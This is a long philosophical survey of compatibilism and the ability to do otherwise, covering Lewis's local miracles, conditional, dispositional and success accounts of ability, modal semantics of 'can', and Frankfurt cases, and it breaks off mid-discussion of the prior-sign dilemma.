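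Beebee traces the problem to two views about laws. On the Humean view, which Lewis held, laws are just especially important regularities in what happens. We can then easily see why someone might be able to act in a way that would have required a different regularity, but it is hard to see why the exception could not be one of that person's own acts. On the necessitarian view, laws constrain what happens. This explains why nobody can perform a law-breaking act, but it also seems to make the official unable to refuse the bribe. Neither view treats acts differently from other events. She concludes that compatibilists should either accept the strong thesis or argue that freedom does not require the ability to do otherwise.

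Graham (2008) argues in *A defense of local miracle compatibilism* that an earlier reply to Beebee fails, and he offers a different defence. In his later review, Graham says that Lewis needs to suppose only that the miracle would have come before the hand went up, and that raising the hand would not have caused it. This is enough to show that being able to raise one's hand does not entail being able to break a law. Beebee grants that in some deterministic worlds people can raise their hands but cannot break laws. She objects that Lewis cannot say why this should be so in every world.

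How damaging this is depends on how incredible it would be for the bidder to have been able to make a decision that the laws ruled out in her circumstances. That ability would certainly be less shocking than the ability to throw a stone faster than light. But Beebee points out that the laws also rule out bending a spoon only in certain circumstances, since anyone can bend the right kind of spoon. So the compatibilist still needs an account of ability that explains why we can decide to bid but cannot bend spoons in the way Lewis's opponent had in mind.

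### The charge that people could work miracles

Van Inwagen answered Lewis in 2004 with a broader definition of a miracle. Suppose the prophet Elijah is in Jerusalem and, ten minutes later, in Babylon. His being in Babylon does not by itself contradict the laws, so Lewis's definition does not count it as law-breaking. But it would obviously be a miracle. Van Inwagen proposes that a miracle is any event inconsistent with the whole truth about the past and the laws. If determinism is true, any act that people are able to perform but don't would be a miracle in this sense. So, he argues, compatibilists credit ordinary people with the ability to work miracles.

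Fischer had already discussed a similar case of Ginet's, in which a typewriter is on Jupiter one minute from now. He replied that getting it there would cause particles to travel faster than light on the way, so his narrow principle explains why nobody can do it. The same applies to Elijah if he has to cross the distance, but not if he vanishes and reappears. This is why Beebee's definition, which refers to the circumstances, is better than Lewis's.

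*Are we free to work miracles?* (2023) objects that van Inwagen's definition is too broad. Suppose that Jesus rose from the dead, contrary to the laws, and that people decorate Easter eggs as a result. After the resurrection, the whole truth about the past is already inconsistent with the laws, so van Inwagen's definition counts every later event as a miracle, including the decorating of the eggs. But Christians distinguish the miracle from its ordinary effects. Similarly, we can call the misfiring neurons in Lewis's brain a miracle without calling the lawful movement of his arm one.

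Van Inwagen could drop the word "miracle" and say it is already incredible that anyone is able to do something such that a law would have been broken. Graham disagrees. He thinks we have firm intuitions about what people can make happen, either by causing it or by doing something that constitutes it, but not about an ability described only in terms of what else would have been the case.

He supports this with an example that does not involve determinism. Alice has a button in front of her but has no desire to press it, and does not. Asked afterwards, she says that she was able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to press it just beforehand. So she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly different, though she could not have changed the past.

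Van Inwagen would deny that Alice was able to press the button, because he thinks people are unable to do things they have no desire to do. That is hard to accept, since we normally think someone can do a thing she doesn't feel like doing. But the example does not directly support the ability Lewis needs. For Alice to have pressed the button, only her earlier desires would have had to be different, whereas Lewis's case requires an exception to a law.

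In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee later sided with Lewis against van Inwagen in denying that acting freely in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But she held that Lewis could not rule out our having that ability, given his view of laws, and suggested that a broadly conditional account of ability would solve this problem.

### Only adding to the actual past

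Fischer has defended a principle that makes the difference between the weak and strong theses irrelevant. On this principle, a person is able to do something only if she does it in some possible world with the same laws as the actual world and the same past up to that moment. The principle holds the past and the laws fixed together, whereas van Inwagen makes separate assumptions about them.

If determinism is true, only one future is consistent with the actual past and the laws. So Lewis was unable to raise his hand, whether or not raising it would have caused a law-breaking event. Fischer (2021), in *Local-Miracle Compatibilism*, concludes that Lewis's reply may work against some versions of the Consequence Argument but does not refute those that rely on a suitable principle about the fixity of the past.

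The principle leads from determinism to incompatibilism in a single step, so a compatibilist will reject it. It therefore needs support from cases that both sides describe the same way. *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Pendergraft 2011) discusses one such case, from Ginet. A woman has taken a drug that puts her brain in a state which, by the laws of nature, keeps her unconscious for at least the next thirty seconds. Clearly she cannot raise her arm five seconds from now. Fischer's principle explains this, because no lawful continuation of the actual past includes her raising it. The narrower principle that no one can do what would be or cause a law-breaking event does not explain it, because raising an arm breaks no law in itself, and she might not have taken the drug.

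Pendergraft replies that Lewis meant the narrower principle to answer the charge that compatibilists believe in fantastic powers, not to explain every inability. The compatibilist can instead explain the drugged woman's inability by saying that her unconsciousness prevents her from choosing to raise her arm.

Pendergraft also reports Graham's variation on the case. Suppose a few undetermined events in the woman's brain could have gone the other way, and that she would then have woken up and raised her arm. There is then a continuation of the actual past, consistent with the laws, in which she raises it, but we would still say she was unable to. This is consistent with Fischer's principle, which states only one requirement for ability. But it shows that incompatibilists also need something more to explain why an unconscious person can't raise her arm, and once they have it, the original drug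 case no longer gives the principle much support.

### Obstacles that would not easily go away

In the 1981 paper, Lewis assumed that people in a deterministic world are sometimes able to do otherwise, but he did not say what such an ability is. He sketched an answer in the autumn of 2000, in an outline for a paper he did not live to write. *Nihil Obstat* (Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle 2020) explains and assesses it. Lewis proposed that someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is something that would cause her not to do it and that would still be there if things had been slightly different.

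A skilled footballer who misses because of a sudden gust of wind was still able to score, since a small change would have removed the gust. Removing shackles or paralysis would take a larger change, so they are real obstacles. Even if small details of the past determined that Lewis's hand would stay on the desk, they were not an obstacle if a slight change in them would have let him raise it. This explains how a person can be determined not to do something and still be able to do it.

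Lewis also considered whether preferring not to do something can be an obstacle to doing it, and thought it depends on how strong the reasons are. If the official's reasons for and against taking the money were finely balanced, she was able to refuse, but if her reasons for taking it were overwhelming, she was not. Beebee and her co-authors doubt that overwhelming reasons are always hard to remove. They imagine a member of a hiring panel who votes for the much better candidate, unaware that an administrator forgot to bring a damning reference for that candidate from his desk. If he had brought it, her preference would have been reversed.

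The outline also contains a short argument for compatibilism. We know that we often have a choice, and we do not know whether determinism is true. So for all we know, we have choices in a deterministic world, and Lewis infers that this is possible. Incompatibilists can object to the last step, because something can be impossible even if we do not know that it is. Before working out a sum, for example, someone may think that for all she knows the answer is 91, even though it could not be 91.

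### Changing the past slightly instead

Lewis keeps the remote past the same and lets the laws be different. Other compatibilists keep the laws the same and say that the past would have been different if he had raised his hand. Their claim is a backtracking counterfactual, a conditional about how earlier events would have differed if a later one had. Pendergraft names Jonathan Bennett and John Perry as compatibilists who hold this view.

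We normally avoid backtracking. Someone looking out of a tenth-floor window at the concrete below may truly say that if she had jumped, she would have been killed. She might also say that if she had jumped, it would only have been because there was a safety net. These cannot both be true in the same sense of the conditional, and Lewis treated the first sense as standard and the second, which backtracks, as special.

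Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, uses the standard sense and still concludes that the past would have been different. He asks what would have happened if you had blinked once more while reading a sentence. It seems that the distant past would have been the same, the laws would still have been true, and anything that follows from these facts would also have been true. But if determinism is true, these claims together imply that if you had blinked once more, you would not have blinked once more. Lewis avoids this result by rejecting the claim about the laws, while Dorr rejects the claim about the past.

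The main difficulty for Dorr's solution is that we constantly rely on the past when we reason about what would have happened. For example, we say that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months. Dorr replies that such reasoning requires only that the past would have been approximately the same. History would have been different all the way back, but by so little that John's earlier breakfasts would have been unaffected.

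Lewis doubted that suitable worlds of this kind exist, because small differences in a world like ours soon grow into large ones. Dorr agrees that small differences grow, but points out that our best deterministic theories have continuous dynamics, so states that start close enough together stay close for any given finite time. If the past is finite, then for any margin of difference, however small, we can find a starting state from which the actual laws produce a history that stays within that margin of actual history until shortly before you blink. The growth of small differences may then help, since a tiny difference in the starting state can lead to an extra blink.

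If Dorr is right, premise 6 of van Inwagen's argument can be true even in the weak sense. Premise 5 is false instead, because if Lewis had raised his hand, H would have been false and L would still have been true. Since no law would have been broken, the bidder's decision could not have been the law-breaking event. The compatibilist has to say that people are able to act in such a way that the remote past would have been slightly different. She can add, as Lewis did about laws, that their acts would not have caused the difference. But this ability conflicts with Fischer's principle just as much as the one Lewis accepted.

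Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, finds both solutions unsatisfactory. If we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of a choice, it seems true that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated. It also seems true that if you had chosen differently, the universe would have started in the same state. Gallow wants to keep both claims. If determinism is true, this seems to require restricting a rule that Lewis and Dorr both rely on, that if certain things would have been true, whatever follows from them would have been true too.

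## Ability as a conditional or a disposition

Lewis and Dorr disagree about what would have been different if someone in a deterministic world had acted otherwise. Neither answer explains what the ability to act otherwise is, or why the official might have been able to refuse the bribe but not to throw a stone faster than light. Compatibilists have traditionally explained ability in terms of how a person's acts depend on her will.

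### The simple conditional analysis

David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power to act or not to act, as the will determines. If we choose to stay still, we may, and if we choose to move, we may do that too. He thought that everyone had this power except prisoners in chains. According to Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, G. E. Moore first stated the idea explicitly as an analysis of "can" in 1912. In its simplest form, the analysis is:

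S could have done A if and only if S would have done A if S had chosen to do A.

Other versions have "tried", "wanted" or "intended" in place of "chosen".

On this analysis, the ability to do otherwise is compatible with determinism. The official could have refused the money if she hands it back in the closest worlds where she chooses to refuse. It makes no difference that earlier events determined her actual choice, because she makes a different choice in those worlds. By contrast, a prisoner in a locked cell could not have left, because he would still have been in the cell if he had chosen to leave.

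Van Inwagen objected that a compatibilist who argues like this is using the analysis as a premise, which itself needs defending. If the Consequence Argument works, it is also an argument against the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes two uses for a theory of ability. Such a theory is unlikely to change an incompatibilist's mind, but it could help someone who already doubts the Consequence Argument understand how people might have unused abilities in a deterministic world.

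Even for that purpose, the analysis has to give the right results in ordinary cases, and it often does. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) imagines a philosophy professor in the middle of a talk. She is able to take off her shoes and leave the room, although she is extremely unlikely to do so. The analysis explains why she is able to, since she would succeed if she tried.

### The putt, the red sweets and the regress

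In 1956 J. L. Austin described a good golfer who misses an easy putt. We would normally say she could have holed it. But it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, because she did try, and she missed. So a person can have an ability even though the conditional is false.

One reply is that the analysis concerns only specific ability, and that at that moment the golfer had only the general ability to hole such putts. This implies that nobody ever has the specific ability to do something she tries and fails to do, however good her chances were. Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, prefers to give up the claim that the conditional is necessary for ability. Compatibilists can accept this, because incompatibilists mainly deny that the conditional is sufficient.

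Keith Lehrer's example from 1968 suggests that the truth of the conditional is not sufficient for ability either. A man is offered a bowl of sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to red ones and cannot bring himself to choose one. Yet it may be true that he would have taken a red sweet if he had chosen to. Van Inwagen gave a similar example of a patient in a coma, who cannot get out of bed but would if he wanted to, because he would then no longer be in a coma. Neither example depends on any view about determinism, so compatibilists cannot dismiss them as begging the question.

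The obvious repair is to add that the person could also have chosen to do the thing. But if we analyse "could have chosen" in the same way, it means that he would have chosen to take the sweet if he had chosen to make that choice. We can then ask whether he could have chosen to make it, and so on without end. If we leave "could have chosen" unanalysed, we have not explained the ability in dispute.

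Donald Davidson tried to stop the regress by replacing the choice with beliefs and desires that would make the act reasonable. Having a desire is not something a person does, so we need not ask whether they were able to do it. This does not solve the problem with the sweets, because Lehrer would have taken a red sweet if he had wanted one, but his aversion stopped him from wanting one.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, change the conditional in a different way. On their account, someone can do A if there is some practically available action such that she would do A if she tried to do that action. This helps with people who succeed only by trying to do something else. For example, someone who tries to breathe normally for five minutes will probably fail, because he will be thinking about his breathing, but he can do it by playing the piano. We could also say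 that choosing a red sweet is not practically available to Lehrer. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the account does not explain what makes an action practically available, and that seems to depend on what the person is able to do.

### Finks and masks

Conditional analyses also fail for objects that have no will. A glass is fragile if it is disposed to break when struck. This seems to mean that it would break if someone struck it, but there are two kinds of counterexample:

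- **Finks:** a fink would remove the disposition just as the test began. Suppose a glass would turn to steel if anyone were about to strike it. It is fragile now, but it would not break if struck.
- **Masks:** a mask leaves the disposition in place but prevents its usual effect. A glass full of packing foam is still fragile, but the foam would stop it breaking.

A similar problem arises for people. In another of Lehrer's examples, a demon has put a device in someone's brain that may paralyse him if he chooses not to act. Suppose he chooses not to act and the device paralyses him. He is now unable to act, but if he had chosen to act, the device would not have paralysed him and he would have acted. So the conditional is true even though he is unable to act.

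In 1997 Lewis proposed a definition of dispositions that deals with finks. Something is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if S occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, S and its having B would together be a cause of R that is complete as far as the thing's intrinsic properties are concerned. The glass would break if someone struck it and it kept its molecular structure. The paralysed man has no property that would lead him to act if he kept it, so he lacks the disposition.

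The foam is still a problem, because a glass protected by it could keep its structure and survive the blow. Kadri Vihvelin therefore counts only "test cases", which exclude masks such as the foam, as well as explosives and other devices that would make a sturdy object break. She requires the response in a suitable proportion of these cases, not in every one, because a fragile vase may have one strong spot.

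Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, finds problems with this definition. We need to know what the disposition is before we can tell which cases are suitable for testing it, so the definition does not reduce dispositions to anything else. It also has some odd results. If someone dropped a soft-boiled egg and it kept its mass and shape, it would bounce, so the definition seems to imply that soft-boiled eggs are disposed to bounce.

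### Abilities as dispositions

These difficulties gave compatibilists some hope. Perhaps the conditional analysis of ability failed only because dispositions in general are not simple conditionals. Michael Smith, Vihvelin and Michael Fara have each tried to explain abilities as dispositions, or bundles of them. Fara's analysis is the easiest to state:

A person has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to do A in C.

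This account correctly implies that the golfer was able to hole the putt she missed, because she is disposed to hole short putts when she tries. One miss doesn't show that she lacks this disposition, just as a glass that survives a fall may still be fragile.

A swimmer whose arms and legs are tied is still disposed to swim when she tries to in ordinary water, so she has the ability to swim in ordinary water. The ropes only mask this disposition. But if the circumstances include the ropes, she is not disposed to swim when she tries, and she lacks the ability to swim in those circumstances. Dispositionalists reason similarly that someone can keep the ability to do otherwise when another person is waiting to stop him, as in Harry Frankfurt's cases.

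The sweets are a harder case because Lehrer's hands work normally, so he seems disposed to take a red sweet when he tries. Fara thinks his analysis can avoid this result, but Clarke doubts it. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz 2021) quotes a related example of Clarke's. Bob intends to wave to Cathy, but a momentary fault in his brain makes it impossible for him even to try. He would have waved if he had managed to try, and he seems to have the disposition to wave, but he was unable to do so.

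Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, also conclude that such accounts keep some of the problems of the conditional analysis. We should expect this, because a better theory of dispositions can only deal with things that interfere between the trying and the act, as finks and masks do. It doesn't help with the cases of Lehrer and Bob, who never try.

### The objection that this is only general ability

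In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) argues that the dispositional accounts do not establish compatibilism even if they give the right results in these cases. She calls general abilities "global" and specific ones "local". Sally has the global ability to sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is present, so she lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. Someone may also have a local ability without the global one. Whittle imagines a person who reliably clears a five-foot bar in one unusual set of conditions and fails in all others.

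Incompatibilists can accept that people in a deterministic world have unused global abilities, because they doubt only the official's local ability to refuse this particular bribe. Whittle argues that the dispositional accounts get their plausibility from global abilities.

Clarke makes a similar objection in terms of what is up to a person. Suppose something would prevent me from doing a thing if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me. I may still have the capacity to do the thing, but whether I exercise that capacity is not up to me.

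Vihvelin gives a partial reply in her 2013 book. She says that a person has the narrow ability to do something if they have what it takes to do it, including the skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use that skill. A guitarist who is sound asleep keeps her skill but loses the narrow ability to play. To have the wide ability, a person must also have the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. A guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if the only guitar is in a locked cupboard, or if a bully will tackle her when she reaches for it. The bound swimmer, likewise, has the narrow ability to swim but not the wide one.

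Vihvelin defends more than general competences, since wide ability is much closer to specific ability. The official was awake and sane, and nothing external stood in her way, so she had the wide ability to refuse. Vihvelin points out that determinism does not surround people with anything like invisible force fields.

Clarke agrees, and thinks incompatibilists should argue that if determinism is true, it is never up to people which of their wide abilities they exercise, instead of claiming that determinism removes those abilities. To refute this argument, compatibilists have to explain what it is for something to be up to a person, as well as show that no obstacle such as sleep, a broken bone or a locked cupboard prevents the person from acting.

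### Two accounts of specific ability

Schlosser agrees with incompatibilists that general ability is not enough for free will. He proposes that S is able to do A if three conditions are met:

1. Doing A is in S's repertoire, roughly the acts she has the skills and physical make-up to perform.
2. If S intended to do A, she would do it because she intended to.
3. S is able to intend to do A.

An agent is able to intend to do A if forming that intention is in her repertoire and she is suitably responsive to reasons. Being responsive requires a pattern of nearby possible worlds, not just one, in which she has a reason to do A and intends to do it for that reason. For example, someone who would vote against a candidate who took bribes from three companies, but not against one who took bribes from four, is not really responding to the bribery as a reason.

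These conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so the missed putt is not a counterexample. Lehrer doesn't meet them, because intending to take a red sweet is not in his repertoire. The bound swimmer doesn't either, because she would not swim even if she intended to. The regress also stops, because an ability to intend depends on how someone responds to reasons, not on a further choice. Schlosser thinks it would make no sense to require voluntary control over what our reasons are.

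On this account, the official was able to refuse if, for instance, she turns the money down in nearby worlds where she knows an inspector is checking the permits, and in similar cases. An incompatibilist can reply that this only shows she would have refused with a better reason, not that she could have refused with the reasons she had. Schlosser answers that control consists in this kind of dependence, and that we should not demand control over the states that explain it. He admits that he cannot refute the strongest version of the Consequence Argument without assuming compatibilism, and claims only a stalemate.

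Sekatskaya and Schurz specify more exactly which worlds matter. In the first version of their account, they keep the laws and let the past differ, as Dorr does. They hold fixed the external facts that affected the act and the agent's "personality frame", which includes her stable character traits, skills and abilities, most basic desires, and desires about which desires should move her to act. Her other desires can differ if they cohere with the frame. She could have done otherwise if she does otherwise in some world of this kind.

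The bound swimmer could not have swum, because the ropes are among the external facts. Bob could not have waved, because his inability is part of what stays the same. Lehrer's aversion belongs to his frame, so he does not take a red sweet in any relevant world. A patient in a coma has no frame in the required sense. The official could have refused if a different passing desire, consistent with her character, would have led her to refuse the same offer.

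One weakness is that the account may need a prior notion of ability. It places phobias in the frame because they are irresistible. Sekatskaya and Schurz say that it is an empirical question which impulses are irresistible, but an irresistible impulse seems to be one that the person is unable to resist.

They also discuss Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other. If his convictions left him only one course of action, their definition implies that he could not have done otherwise, though he seems to have acted freely. They suggest that we might also count an act as free if it follows from the agent's personality frame, but in those cases freedom would no longer require alternatives.

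### Which facts "can" holds fixed

Another approach treats "can" as a word for possibility whose meaning varies with the conversation. Lewis sketched it in 1976, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed it in detail. On this view, "S can do A" is true if and only if S does A in some possible world compatible with the facts relevant in the context.

Lewis pointed out that, unlike an ape, he could speak Finnish, because he had a suitable larynx and nervous system. But he could not have worked as an interpreter in Helsinki, because he had never learned the language. These claims are consistent because we hold fixed only the facts about his anatomy in the first, and also what he had learned in the second.

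If we hold fixed the official's character and surroundings but not every detail of the past, there may be a possible world where she refuses, but if determinism is true and we hold fixed the whole past and the laws, there is none. Van Inwagen thinks the relevant facts are the whole past and the laws, while Christian List includes all the facts about people as agents but not all the physical facts. Two people who seem to disagree about whether she can refuse may therefore both be saying something true, but we still have to decide which sense of "can" matters for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a good theory of the word "can" may not be a theory of ability, since it would be odd if what someone is able to do depended on the interests of the people talking about her.

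### Kenny's cards

Anthony Kenny objected in 1975 that ability does not follow the logic of possibility. Given a pack of cards, he can pick a card on request that is either red or black, but he cannot pick a red card on request or a black one on request.

Suppose that "can" means that he does the thing in some relevant possible world. Since he can pick a red or black card, there is a relevant world where he picks one. If the card he picks in that world is red, then he can pick a red card, and if it is black, then he can pick a black card. So whatever facts we hold fixed, he must have at least one of the abilities he seems to lack.

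Many people have replied that ability requires a guarantee. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) formalises this idea in a logic of agency and obligation, where [i]φ means that agent i sees to it that φ is true, and ◇[i]φ means that this is possible. Kenny can see to it that his card is red or black, but no choice open to him guarantees red. The paper uses this sense of ability as one interpretation of "can" in the principle that if someone ought to do something, she can do it, and distinguishes it from mere possibility.

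In other cases, ability does not require a guarantee of success. Even an excellent golfer cannot guarantee that she will hole a putt, but we still say she is able to.

### Counting successes

On Romy Jaster's success view, having an ability requires reliable, rather than guaranteed, success. In a simplified version, someone has the ability to do A if and only if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it.

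Suppose there are 100 equally relevant situations in which a golfer intends to hole a short putt, and a 70 percent success rate is high enough.

| Conditions | Situations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Gusty | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

A golfer who holes a putt in 80 of 100 situations has the general ability to hole it. If she misses on a calm day, she still had the specific ability, because her success rate in calm conditions is 95 percent. On a gusty day she lacks the specific ability, even if she happens to hole the putt. In Kenny's card example, the chance of drawing a red card is about 50 percent, which is below the threshold for ability. The bound swimmer has the general ability to swim, because she usually succeeds in ordinary situations, but she lacks the specific ability because she never succeeds when tied up.

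It is less clear how the account applies to the sweets example. If we include situations in which Lehrer somehow intends to take a red one, he succeeds in nearly all of them, so the account implies that he is able to take one. If no relevant situations are of that kind, he has no success rate. The account must therefore also require that the person be able to form the intention, or at least that he form it in some relevant situation.

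The mathematical difficulty that Clarke raises for Vihvelin's similar appeal to proportions also arises here. The person may succeed in uncountably many possible situations and fail in uncountably many others, in which case we need some way of weighting them before we can speak of a proportion.

### Lucky throws and recent work on "can"

Mandelkern argues that ability requires neither a guarantee nor a high success rate. Susie, a wild darts player, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If we ask how likely she is to be able to hit it at 3 pm, the natural answer is 0.1 percent. But if ability requires a high success rate, the answer should be zero, because we already know that she will not be able to.

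Suppose a basketball player is 50 percent likely to take a shot, and 10 percent likely to score if she takes it. The probability that she will score is 5 percent, but Mandelkern thinks the probability that she can make the shot is 10 percent. This matches the probability that she will score if she tries, as we would expect on a conditional analysis.

He thinks Kenny's example seems convincing because it is hard to imagine what trying to draw a red card would involve. If we imagine someone who believes she can influence the card by thinking about red, it becomes natural to say there is a 50 percent chance that she can draw a red one.

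These judgments support a conditional analysis only on some accounts of conditionals. On Lewis's account, it is false that Susie would hit the bullseye if she tried, because she misses in some of the closest worlds where she tries. The judgments are also about a single throw, so they are consistent with the view that a general ability to hit bullseyes requires reliability.

In *Ability Modals and Homogeneity*, Kendrick (2025) starts from an asymmetry between "can" and "can't". It sounds contradictory to say that John can't hit the bullseye but will hit it on this throw. So "can't" seems to imply "won't", and in standard logic it follows that anyone who does something can do it. But if John trips while drunk and his dart happens to hit the bullseye, we hesitate to say he had the ability.

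Kendrick compares this with how we talk about groups. "The professors went to lunch" means roughly that all of them went, while "The professors didn't go to lunch" means that none of them did. If half of them went, neither sentence seems right. Similarly, he proposes that "can" means that some available action would guarantee the result, while "can't" means that the result is impossible. This explains why many people are reluctant to call Bob either able or unable to hit the bullseye if he hits it one time in ten.

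Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* keeps the simpler view that "can" expresses possibility, but adds that a claim about ability presupposes that some state of the person is causally sufficient for the act. Mandelkern objects that the question about Susie's chances would then be defective, because we know that nothing about her is sufficient for a bullseye. But the question seems to have a good answer.

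"Was able to" often implies that the person did the thing, as in "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night." Boylan and Schultheis observe in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that on this reading the sentence also presupposes that Luc tried. If the sentence also means that he would succeed if he tried, it follows that he succeeded. In this sense the official was not able to refuse, since she took the money, but this has nothing to do with determinism. Compatibilists and incompatibilists are arguing about the other sense, in which people can have been able to do things they never tried to do.

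Kendrick's proposal also affects libertarians. Suppose the official's choice was undetermined, with a one in ten chance that she would refuse, and that nothing she could have done would have guaranteed a refusal. On his account, it would be false that she could not have refused, because refusing was possible. But it would not follow that she could have refused in the full sense, so a libertarian would still have to explain how she controlled the outcome.

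## Frankfurt's cases: responsibility without alternatives

If the official could not have refused the bribe, it seems wrong to blame her for taking it. This inference relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. Compatibilists and incompatibilists usually both took the principle for granted until Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it is false. If he is right, the official could deserve blame even if the Consequence Argument is sound.

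### Why people accept the principle

"I had no choice" is a common excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals a colleague's lunch. We stop blaming him if we learn that a bully coerced him or that a neurological disorder compelled him. But people in these situations usually lack other things besides alternatives, such as normal control over their behaviour, so the examples do not show whether it is the lack of alternatives that excuses them.

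A more direct argument uses the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, then she ought not to have robbed it, which implies that she could have refrained. This argument does not cover praise, because someone who acts well has done what she ought to do. David Widerker makes a similar point by asking what a person without alternatives should have done instead.

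Defenders of the principle qualify it to allow that a person may be responsible for an unavoidable act if the character or condition that led to it came partly from earlier acts she could have avoided. If Tom gets drunk and then can't help punching someone, we still blame him because he chose to drink. Defenders can explain our praise for Luther in the same way, even if his conscience left him only one option. A counterexample to the principle therefore has to involve someone whose responsibility does not derive from earlier avoidable acts.

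### Jones and Black

In Frankfurt's first examples, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible for what he does. But suppose Jones would have given in to the threat if he hadn't already decided to act, and he acts only on that earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then as responsible as if there had been no threat. One could object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example.

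In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but will intervene only if he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide to do something else, Black will make sure that Jones decides on the act and performs it. Black might use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers choose any method they think would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. As it turns out, Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

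Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. This contradicts the principle of alternative possibilities.

Usually, the circumstances that leave someone without alternatives also lead them to act as they do. In Jones's case, Black removes the alternatives without influencing what Jones does. Without Black, Jones would do the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that Jones's lack of alternatives is irrelevant to his responsibility, because it doesn't help explain his act. "I couldn't have done otherwise" works as an excuse only when we assume that it explains what the person did.

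This explanation may apply to too many cases. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, reports an objection from Carl Ginet about a man who wrongly believes that he can stop the rain by praying and decides not to pray. His inability does not explain why he didn't stop the rain, since he would have let it rain even if he could have stopped it. By Frankfurt's reasoning, he seems responsible for failing to stop the rain, which is absurd.

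Perhaps responsibility for failing to do something requires the ability to do it, even if responsibility for an act does not require the ability to avoid it. Fischer and Mark Ravizza held this view for a time but later gave it up. One counterexample is a lazy lifeguard who never considers saving a drowning swimmer. He has a dormant fear he does not know about, which would have paralysed him if he had considered it. He still seems responsible for not trying.

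### What the case leaves open about determinism

Frankfurt considered replacing the principle with a weaker one, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it because he could not have done otherwise. He saw that incompatibilists could still use this version, because if determinism is true, the causes that lead a person to act also leave him no alternative. So he proposed instead that a person is not responsible if he did something *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Under this principle, someone who does what he really wants to do can be responsible even if determinism is true.

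But the story of Jones and Black does not support the word "only". Black has no influence on what Jones does, whereas deterministic causes would produce the act. Fischer illustrates the difference with two neurologists. One directly produces all of a person's desires and decisions. The other only watches someone, and would intervene if that person showed any sign of deciding differently. Neither victim can do otherwise, but only the first is actually controlled by the neurologist. An incompatibilist can accept that the second victim is responsible and argue that determinism would put everyone in a position more like the first victim's.

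Libertarians can agree with Frankfurt that Jones is responsible although Black left him no alternative. Nothing in the story seems to require that earlier events determined Jones's decision, so a libertarian can say that he is responsible because the decision was undetermined. If Frankfurt's example works, it undermines one argument that determinism rules out responsibility, but it does not show that the two are compatible.

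### Flickers of freedom

In Fischer's version of the story, Black has a computer that monitors Jones's brain during an election. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for Carter, the computer will make him decide to vote for Reagan and do so. Jones decides on his own to vote for Reagan.

An obvious reply is that Jones had an alternative, because he could have shown an inclination to vote for Carter. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". This one does little to defend the principle, because an inclination may not be something Jones does, and it comes before the decision we hold him responsible for.

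Peter van Inwagen found a flicker of freedom in the vote itself. He argued that the same event could not have had different causes. If the computer had intervened, Jones would still have voted for Reagan, but that vote would have been a different event from his actual one. So Jones could have prevented the particular vote for which he is responsible. Van Inwagen denies that Jones is responsible for the fact that he votes for Reagan in one way or another, which he could not have prevented. Margery Naylor's version does not rely on this theory of events. She points out that Jones could have avoided voting for Reagan *on his own*.

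Fischer doubts van Inwagen's theory because it is not obvious that the attack on Pearl Harbor would have been a different attack if the Emperor of Japan had ordered it in different words. His main objection, which also applies to Naylor's version, is that people who think responsibility requires alternatives normally mean that the person could have deliberately done something else, as a result of his own reasoning. If the computer had intervened, something different would have happened, but Jones would not have chosen it, because the computer would have overridden his reasoning. Fischer concludes that such an alternative is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible.

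Some defenders of the principle reply that the alternative need not be an action. It may matter because it shows that nothing determined what Jones actually did. But then the absence of determinism would make him responsible, and the alternative would only be a sign of it. In *Moral Responsibility and the Flicker of Freedom*, Capes defends the stronger claim that these cases confirm the principle, because they reduce the agent's freedom but do not extinguish it. This is most plausible if we blame Jones specifically for voting as he did on his own, since he could have avoided that. But Jones knew nothing about the computer, so he could not have chosen between voting on his own and having it make him vote that way.

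### The dilemma about the sign

The computer needs some way to predict what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he makes one decision and never before he makes the other. In Fischer's example, the computer stays inactive because it detects a sign that Jones will vote for Reagan. Robert Kane, Widerker and Ginet developed an objection from the premise that this sign either guarantees his decision or does not.

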